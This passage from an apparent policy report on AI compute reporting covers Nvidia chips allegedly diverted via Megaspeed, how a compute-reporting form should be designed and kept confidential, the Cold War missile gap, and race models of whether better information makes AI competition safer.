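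That doesn't show that the missing chips went to China. Some could have been in storage, at sites Nvidia didn't visit or with another buyer. An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that the company had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. The official wouldn't say whether the stored chips accounted for all the missing ones. Epoch AI's smuggling model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted no chips.

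The published figures are also inconsistent. More than half of the 136,000 imported chips were Blackwells, so at most 68,000 were older models. Inventory details shared with US officials listed only a few thousand Blackwells at the data centers. If that is right, about 80,000 of the 86,000 catalogued chips were older models, which is more than the customs records contain. The customs data may be incomplete, or the counts may cover different dates or places. A list of the chips' serial numbers, with a date and address for each, would show which explanation is correct.

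Nvidia gave different accounts to the public and to Congress. In mid-November 2025, the company said publicly that its visits had confirmed that the chips were "where they are supposed to be". But its general counsel, Tim Teter, told two House committees in December 2026 that in October 2025 he had called for a block on sales to Megaspeed, because Nvidia couldn't satisfactorily inspect one of Megaspeed's Malaysian sites. According to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026), Nvidia didn't tell the US government about the block or automatically notify all the server makers that use its chips.

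The date of the block is also in dispute. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Departments of Commerce and Justice Issue Rare Joint-Statement* reports that the two departments put it in June 2025. Another batch of Blackwells reached Megaspeed in November, after both dates. The batch may already have been on its way, or a server maker may not have known about the block. A reporting law could require suppliers to tell BIS as soon as they stop selling to a customer over fears of diversion, and BIS could then warn other suppliers.

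In November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to its trade blacklist because of a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS did not say in the rule that a diversion occurred. Singapore investigated Megaspeed's former chief executive and released her, finding no basis for prosecution, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). The United States and Singapore are still investigating the company.

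Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. It has hired an American law firm to inventory all its processors (Cheong, 2026, *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*). The inventory will be most convincing if the lawyers visit every site at about the same time, so that nobody can move chips between visits, and compare the serial numbers with the suppliers' records. Even a complete and accurate inventory wouldn't show who was using the chips. Megaspeed rents capacity to Alibaba, so chips that never left Malaysia could still add to the compute available to a Chinese company.

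### Following a chip after its first sale

Nvidia often loses track of chips after selling them, and Teter confirmed that it doesn't know the location of every export-controlled chip it ships abroad. The company is introducing a tracking system called Fleet Intelligence, which has more than 100,000 chips enrolled, but it had shipped about seven million Hopper and Blackwell chips by October 2025. Teter also said the system wasn't well suited to the Hopper generation, which includes the H200s that the US now allows Nvidia to sell in China.

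The notices that Grunewald and Fist proposed for the Center for a New American Security would help fill this gap. When chips change hands, the old and new owners should each file a notice so that the two can be checked against each other. Each notice should give the serial numbers, the date, the new address and both ultimate parent companies. If a distributor received 1,000 chips, filed notices for 600 and had 150 in its warehouse, it would have to account for the other 250.

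A smuggler would not file an honest notice, but the last honest owner would name the company that received the chips, so investigators would know which company to look at first. It is also easier to prove that a company failed to file a notice than that it knew its customer was a smuggler.

Records from the buyer's side can help trace restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts that went through companies without credentials. It also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, in trade data from 2023 to 2025. These shipments went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China.

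These findings are better evidence of smuggling routes than of how much is smuggled. At the price per H100e implied by the largest smuggling cases, $13.4 million would buy about 750 to 900 H100e, roughly 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, since it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents.

C4ADS also found that Megaspeed has a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. An Nvidia spokesperson had said that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. Both could be true if a person with Chinese ties owns shares through companies elsewhere, so a notice that named only direct shareholders would not be enough.

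### Missing and careless reports

Making a report compulsory doesn't guarantee that companies will send it. In the first round of the EU's data-center energy reporting, in 2024, only about a third of the data centers required to report appear to have done so. Tripling the reported total would give a good estimate only if the missing data centers were similar to those that reported. If the third that reported used 60% of the electricity, tripling their figures would overstate the total by 80%.

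Before the first deadline, officials need a list of who should report, drawn from records of grid connections, building permits and chip sales. Software can catch some careless answers by flagging impossible figures. For example, a site with a 1-megawatt connection can't use more than 8,760 megawatt-hours in a 365-day year, and a data center can't use less electricity than the computers inside it.

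The penalty also has to deter companies from refusing to report. The Defense Production Act (DPA) sets a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, for willfully refusing to answer. The fine is trivial for a company that spends $140 million on one training run. Prison is a stronger threat if the law makes a named executive responsible for the report. At Nvidia, the responsible executive would have been hard to identify. Teter said several departments shared responsibility for export controls, but chief executive Jensen Huang had testified the day before that Teter was mainly in charge.

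Severe penalties can also do harm. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) warns that a duty to disclose safety tests could lead some developers to test less thoroughly. It suggests protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in reporting, while punishing negligent or deliberate misreporting and using approved independent auditors to detect it. The same approach would suit compute reports, so that a company that finds and corrects its own counting error is better off than one that hides it.

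### Units and definitions

Honest companies can still report figures that aren't comparable. A developer might have 10,000 H100s running, another 5,000 that it received in December and will install in March, and 20,000 that it rents from a cloud company. It could truthfully report having 10,000, 15,000, 30,000 or 35,000 chips. If it reported total computing speed instead, and could choose between 16-bit and 8-bit precision, its answer could range from 9.9 to 69.3 exaflops, a sevenfold difference.

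| Item | Rule for the form | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Companies count chips by exact model, and the agency converts them at one stated precision | Mixing 16-bit and 8-bit figures |
| Date | Companies report for the last day of the quarter, and add the quarter's highest figure | Mixing old and new stocks, or hiding a temporary peak |
| Status | Delivered, installed and working chips go in separate boxes | Treating purchases as usable compute |
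| Ownership | The ultimate parent reports for every company it controls, and one named partner reports for each joint venture | Counting a chip twice or missing it |
| Renting | The owner reports the chips, and the customer reports the chip-hours it used | Adding owned and rented chips together |

Even "chip" needs a definition. Each Blackwell processor contains two dies, and Nvidia has sometimes counted every die as a separate processor, which doubles the total. Server counts are even less reliable. In November 2026, Singapore charged an executive over questionable purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. At eight chips per server, they would hold about 7,300 Nvidia chips, but an official who knew only the number of servers couldn't be sure they held any.

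### Splitting to stay below a threshold

Some companies will split up their compute to stay below whatever threshold lawmakers set. If the threshold were 50,000 H100e, a company with 60,000 could put half in each of two subsidiaries, or a developer could rent 12,000 from each of five cloud companies. Lawmakers can prevent both by applying the threshold to the total compute that a parent company and its subsidiaries own or rent. Officials could check the rented compute against the cloud companies' customer records.

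Combining subsidiaries' figures can also mislead. An investment company that controlled three unrelated developers would look like one large laboratory, so the form should list each subsidiary's figures separately below the total.

A developer could keep each stage of training below a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations by training a model with 6 × 10²⁵, saving it under a new name and training it with another 6 × 10²⁵. The finished model would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the count should include the compute used to train every earlier version the model was built on. If a developer starts from another company's open-weight model and doesn't know how much compute it took, the developer can at least name the model.

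Officials should also check companies just below the reporting threshold. They could ask companies with more than 25,000 H100e for a short annual statement and audit a few at random. If many companies had about 49,000 H100e, the threshold would probably be affecting how they organize their fleets.

### What confidentiality law protects

The US Defense Production Act protects a company's answers if the president considers them confidential or the company asks the government to keep them confidential. An official who willfully discloses them faces up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. But the president can lift this protection for reasons of national defense, and the act doesn't limit officials to using the answers for statistics.

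A stricter law, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018, would keep answers to the proposed data-center survey from BIS's enforcement staff. An agency that collects a company's answers under this law can use them only for statistical purposes unless the company consents. An employee who willfully reveals them faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

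The stricter law gives companies less reason to lie, but statisticians who noticed 50,000 missing chips couldn't tell investigators which company had lost them. Collecting two sets of reports would be better. BIS would receive notices of chip transfers, which it needs for enforcement, and a statistical agency would receive figures on research compute, staff and plans. BIS could send copies of its notices to the statisticians for matching, and they would send back only totals. Congress might have to authorize this exchange.

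Neither law protects the reports from spies. A rival that stole a single database of every company's plans would learn where the next large clusters will be, when they will open and who will use them. The locations would also help a saboteur. The government can reduce the damage from a theft by storing company names separately from the figures, keeping the most sensitive files off the internet and deleting old plans that it no longer needs. It doesn't need model weights or descriptions of training methods to count compute, so it shouldn't collect them for that purpose. BIS's 2024 plan to have companies send their first notices by email would be a poor model for submitting these reports securely.

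### How a total can reveal one company

Publishing only totals isn't always safe either, because a company can subtract its own figure. Statisticians often use the p% rule to find totals that reveal too much. A total is unsafe if:

total − largest company − second-largest company < p% of the largest company

Suppose that in one state company A has 500,000 H100e, B has 300,000, C has 40,000 and D has 10,000. The total is 850,000, of which C and D have 50,000. If p is 15, C and D would need at least 75,000, which is 15% of A's amount, so the agency shouldn't publish the total. If it did, B could subtract its own 300,000 and learn that A had at most 550,000, which is only 10% too high.

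The agency could combine this state with a neighbor where three other small companies have a total of 100,000 H100e. The remainder would rise to 150,000, and B's best upper limit for A would be 650,000, which is 30% too high and passes the test. But the agency couldn't also publish the neighbor's total, because B could subtract that as well.

A national total for the United States would easily pass. If five hyperscalers own 71% of a world stock of 20 million H100e, they have 14.2 million. Google has about five million of those. Even if the second-largest company had as many as Google, the other companies would have at least 4.2 million, or 84% of Google's holdings.

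Detailed tables are riskier. A total for Google's TPUs would mostly reflect Google's holdings. If only one company opened a large cluster in a quarter, the change in the national total could reveal the cluster's size. The agency should apply the rule to changes as well as totals, and keep its value of p secret so that nobody can use it to narrow down a company's figure.

### Who should see what

Kolt and colleagues list four qualities a government body needs if it is to receive sensitive AI reports: good information security, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to act, and independence. They expect governments to need significant time and talent to develop all four. No American agency obviously has them all for measuring compute. BIS has the authority and the export records, but it would be judging the success of its own controls. CAISI can test models but doesn't run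 large business surveys. The Energy Information Administration runs such surveys but would need help with AI chips.

A small joint team under a statistical agency would probably work best. It would need survey statisticians, accountants, chip and data-center engineers, AI researchers who can recognize an implausible account of research compute, and investigators who can trace company ownership in several languages. Security staff should be able to refuse an official's request for a company's file.

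Kolt and colleagues also propose "differential disclosure", in which a developer would give details of its training runs, including compute and data, only to the government. It would share safety incidents, dangerous abilities and safeguards more widely, with independent experts and developers that contribute their own reports. The proposal would also let a developer withhold some information from parts of the government, so a biosecurity agency, for example, might receive findings that other agencies don't.

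They designed this system for safety, but it can be adapted to compute:

| Information | Who would see it |
|---|---|
| Serial numbers and transfers between companies | BIS and the matching team |
| Each company's research compute and planned clusters | The matching team |
| National totals, growth rates and error ranges | Policy officials |
| Totals that pass the p% rule | The public |
| Safety incidents, without company names where possible | Other developers and outside experts |

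Kolt and colleagues note that readers can sometimes identify a developer from the tests it ran, so removing a company's name may not keep it anonymous. They also say that some information fits more than one grade of secrecy. For example, an advanced method for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard that others could use and a capability that the developer would want to keep from competitors. Someone has to decide such cases individually, and a developer is likely to argue for the more secret grade.

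## Would better information calm the competition or intensify it?

The argument for mandatory reporting depends on better estimates leading to better decisions. The Cold War "missile gap" partly supports this, because false estimates of Soviet strength influenced American elections and weapons spending for about four years. But in formal models of technology races, accurate information can also do harm, because rivals who learn that they are nearly level may take more risks to win.

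### The missile gap

The Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In December, American intelligence agencies estimated that it could have 500 ICBMs ready for use between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). By February 1960 the agencies had lowered their forecast, but not nearly enough. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, reprint a comparison of that forecast with the number of launchers the Soviet Union really had:

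| Date | Forecast of February 1960 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 91 |

The figure of 500 originally referred to bombers. The journalist Fred Kaplan, whose account Bird and Bird include, writes that the Air Force had predicted about 500 long-range Soviet bombers, partly because it thought an attack on the United States would need that many. CIA economists disproved the forecast by reading the tail numbers on photographed planes. They found numbers ending in 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 25 to 29, so the factory was building bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. Air Force analysts then kept the figure of 500 and applied it to missiles.

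In August 1960 the first fully successful American spy satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. Analysts still needed another year to rule out additional missiles across a very large country. In September 1961 they cut their estimate of the current Soviet missile force to between 10 and 25 launchers.

By then the error had affected both spending and politics. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the US government started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1958 and 1960. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, rejects the later excuse that Kennedy didn't know the truth until he became president. In the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, former intelligence official Greg Thielmann cites research which found that Kennedy preferred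 the Air Force's numbers to what the Eisenhower administration told him. Better estimates existed, but Kennedy had little reason to use them while he was campaigning on the gap.

President Eisenhower used better information to resist demands for a larger response to the alleged missile gap. He had asked an aide what happened to the earlier bomber gap and learned how weak its assumptions had been. But he couldn't fully explain himself in public because the U-2 flights were secret.

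The corrected estimate didn't end the buildup. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, told the public broadcaster WGBH that by February or March 1961 the Pentagon's leaders had concluded that the gap favored the United States. He said so publicly that October. The United States had about 40 ICBMs in 1961 and more than 1,000 by 1965, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). The Soviet force was growing too. A later American estimate, since published by the US State Department, projected that it would have 205 to 235 launchers by mid-1964.

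Estimates can also be too low. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) argued that the United States had underestimated Soviet deployments for far longer than the three years or so that it overestimated them during the missile gap. A government whose only lesson from the missile gap was to distrust alarming estimates would have been wrong for much of the decade after 1961.

### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

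The danger in the missile gap came from a lack of information, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race that is more dangerous when the competitors know more. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score always wins.

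The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works without a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 minus "enmity" if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and each draws a random capability between 0 and 2. Team A draws 1.2 and Team B draws 1.0. The outcome depends on what the teams know.

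If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose complete safety. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry one more point of risk. The gain and the loss cancel, so the team has no reason to cut safety.

If both capabilities are public, Team B knows it is just behind and can catch up only by dropping its precautions. It loses nothing by doing so, because it considers A's victory as bad as a disaster. Team A can see this, so it has to cut its safety to 0.2 to raise its score to 1.0, the most that B could reach. Team A then wins, with an 80% chance of disaster.

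Armstrong and colleagues' formulas also cover teams that know only their own capability. Each such team chooses a safety level of half its capability. The table gives the chance of disaster for A and B, for a pair that is far apart, and on average over all possible pairs.

| What the teams know | Capabilities 1.2 and 1.0 | Capabilities 1.8 and 0.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
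| Their own capability | 40% | 10% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 80% | 0% | 42% |

Public information makes the close race much more dangerous and the unequal one completely safe. On average it raises the risk in this example, but different assumptions can reverse that result. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities run only from 0 to 0.5, the average risk is 67% with public information and 78% when teams know only their own capability.

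The safest case, in which developers don't know their own capabilities, is the least realistic today. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could argue that AI researchers were effectively in that position, because nobody knew which methods would lead to advanced AI. Today's leading developers know a lot about their own progress and can test one another's released models, so a reporting law would somewhat improve the partial knowledge they already have.

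### When a small lead decides the race

The assumption that the highest score always wins is a strong one, since a weaker research team sometimes gets lucky. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace it with a probability:

chance that A wins = exp(*m* × A's score) ÷ [exp(*m* × A's score) + exp(*m* × B's score)]

The parameter *m* is the race's "decisiveness". If A's score is 0.2 higher than B's, A wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1 and 88% of the time when *m* is 10. A competitor is tempted to cut safety only if the extra speed is likely to change who wins.

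This reverses the earlier result for many races. Unless decisiveness is high, public information is safer than private information, because teams that are far apart compete less hard and teams that are close gain little by cutting corners. In one simulation with high enmity, public information was more dangerous when decisiveness (*m*) was above about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.2 gives about a 77% chance of winning.

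Whether disclosing AI capabilities is wise depends on how much a lead of a few months is worth. If followers can soon copy whatever the leader does, as they mostly have since 2023, decisiveness is fairly low and disclosure should help. If AI comes to do most AI research, a small lead could grow quickly, and news that two countries are level could be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 against hype about rapid progress and cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Many forecasters now expect it much sooner, so that advice may no longer favor disclosure as clearly.

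In a version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model where the losing side can also cause a disaster, both sides choose less safety because each gets less of the benefit of its own caution. This version seems closer to AI, where a developer in second place can still release a dangerous system or lose control of one.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simplified race chose unsafe development more often. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Showing a rival that it is behind could therefore make it less careful, while credible evidence that the leader is acting safely could make it more careful. However, the participants weren't governments, and their choices couldn't cause a real disaster.

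### Exact figures for one side

A reporting law would give the US government precise figures for American companies and much less precise ones for Chinese companies. The missile gap shows how this can exaggerate a rival's strength. According to the CIA, people compared estimated Soviet capabilities with planned American programs. Thielmann adds that until January 1960 the Pentagon gave Congress the number of missiles the Soviet Union could build, which was much larger than the number it was likely to build. An official could make the same mistake by comparing the chips that American companies are running with all the chips that Chinese companies might have bought.

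During the space race, US rockets exploded in front of reporters, while the Soviet Union hid its accidents. Reports from American AI companies would similarly disclose many idle chips, late data centers and safety incidents. Officials who read these reports every quarter but saw nothing comparable from China might conclude that only American companies have such problems.

Complete American data could make the American lead over China look larger than it is if analysts count every American chip but only the Chinese chips they can trace.

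Precise American data also do little to narrow estimates of the ratio between the two countries' compute. Suppose outsiders put American compute at 13 to 17 million H100e and use ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million for the compute Chinese companies can use. The American lead could be anywhere from 2.7-fold to 9.4-fold. If reports showed that the American figure was exactly 15 million, the range would still be 3.1-fold to 8.3-fold.

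Reports from American companies could be more useful for testing the methods analysts use on China. Analysts could estimate the compute at 50 American data centers from satellite images and chip sales before seeing the companies' reports, and then compare the two. If the estimates were usually 20% too low, analysts would have a reason to raise their estimates for China, provided the Chinese sites were similar.

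To estimate the size of the Soviet missile program, CIA analysts asked American contractors what it took to deploy ICBMs, and worked out that a large program would need up to 500,000 construction workers. They found no sign of such an effort, but large areas of the Soviet Union were still unphotographed, so the estimates stayed high. Soviet leaders had in fact decided to deploy their bulky first ICBM only in very small numbers. The analysts could use American experience to work out what a large program would look like, but they needed evidence from inside the Soviet Union to learn whether one existed.

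### Who should see the results

A government with better figures could keep them secret, publish totals, share them with allies or exchange them with rivals.

Secrecy protects companies and keeps the public from learning that a race is close, but it also lets officials release only the numbers that suit them. During the missile gap, analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, received only Air Force estimates. They thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against attacks by 150 or 250 missiles, but they didn't know that the Army and Navy expected only about 50. Secrecy may also fail to keep information from the rival. The historian John Prados said in *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, a John F. Kennedy Presidential Library panel discussion, that a Soviet spy had access to the American estimates. Soviet leaders could therefore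 have known estimates that were kept from American voters.

Publishing national totals would make selective leaks less effective, especially if the government gave an error range and explained why its agencies disagreed. China would learn little from a total for existing American compute, since outside analysts already publish good estimates. Plans for future clusters are more sensitive, and publishing them could prompt Beijing to match projects that American companies later cancel.

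Allies can provide information as well as receive it. Malaysia could share its chip permits, Japan could share its cloud companies' customer records, and the United States could match both against its own data. The governments wouldn't need to exchange companies' research plans, which an ally with its own AI industry might be tempted to use.

An exchange with China would be the hardest to arrange. One possible tool is an international chip registry, an option in the survey by Sastry and colleagues, which would record who owns each AI chip and where it is. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a registry could start from its output. For chips made in China, though, the registry would depend on China's declarations. Chinese owners of smuggled chips would also have to reveal them to the United States, which is trying to stop the smuggling. They would probably refuse unless the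 United States promised not to use the registry to enforce its export controls, and such a promise seems unlikely while it is tightening them.

A registry also needs a way to check its entries. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief, lists what governments could verify now or soon, including the amount of compute, roughly where it is, and how it is split between training and inference. The board describes a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and cloud companies would check for that notice before supplying the compute. The board considers this technically feasible but does not address the politics.

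Rivals would want a way to check each other's reports. The board suggests sealed power meters and network monitors that detect tampering, which could show how heavily chips were being used without revealing the calculation. It also suggests neutral data centers that the parties would build and guard together. Experts disagree widely about building verification into the chips. The most optimistic expect it to take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible. A developer could avoid some checks by renting compute in a country outside the agreement.

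Even perfect technology wouldn't give a weaker country a reason to take part. On the same panel, the historian Timothy Naftali said that Soviet leaders knew they were behind and hid it because they feared the United States would take advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure by the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous buildup. But Soviet leaders were unlikely to offer it, because it would have exposed their weakness. The UN board sees a similar problem in AI, where even a data center's location or capacity could reveal strategic information.

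### Staying ahead or holding back

People who want the United States to stay ahead have good reasons to want better data. The data would show which chip routes to close and whether export controls were working. They could also make the leader more careful. A government that knows it is eight months ahead can use two of those months for safety tests and still be ahead, while one that believes it is level may not risk the delay. The race model predicts that the leader will choose more safety as its known lead grows, but also that it will cut safety if the data show that the lead is small.

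Some supporters of this view would accept estimates that are too high, as Kennedy did when he said, "I want us to err on the side of security." But a rival that sees a country respond to a mistaken estimate may not know the estimate was wrong. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that one country's reasonable precaution can look like aggression to another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing by one country makes its opponents more likely to race too. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing also encourages secrecy. That secrecy would make the next estimate less accurate.

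People who favor mutual restraint want many of the same figures for a different purpose. Two countries can't agree to limit their compute without agreeing on how much each has, and neither will keep to a limit for long if it can't check the other. Secret intelligence is of limited use here because China couldn't check American claims. Supporters of restraint should therefore want reports that the government could later exchange, with details such as each site's chip count and power capacity but no customers' names or research methods. They still have to explain why China would agree to inspections, and what the United States should do if inspections showed that China was closer than expected.

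A rival might agree if it got something in return. *The IAEA Solution* models a deal in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. When the rewards for leading are high, the deal works only for some sizes of the gap between the countries, so negotiators would need a reasonably good measure of that gap to know whether to offer the deal.
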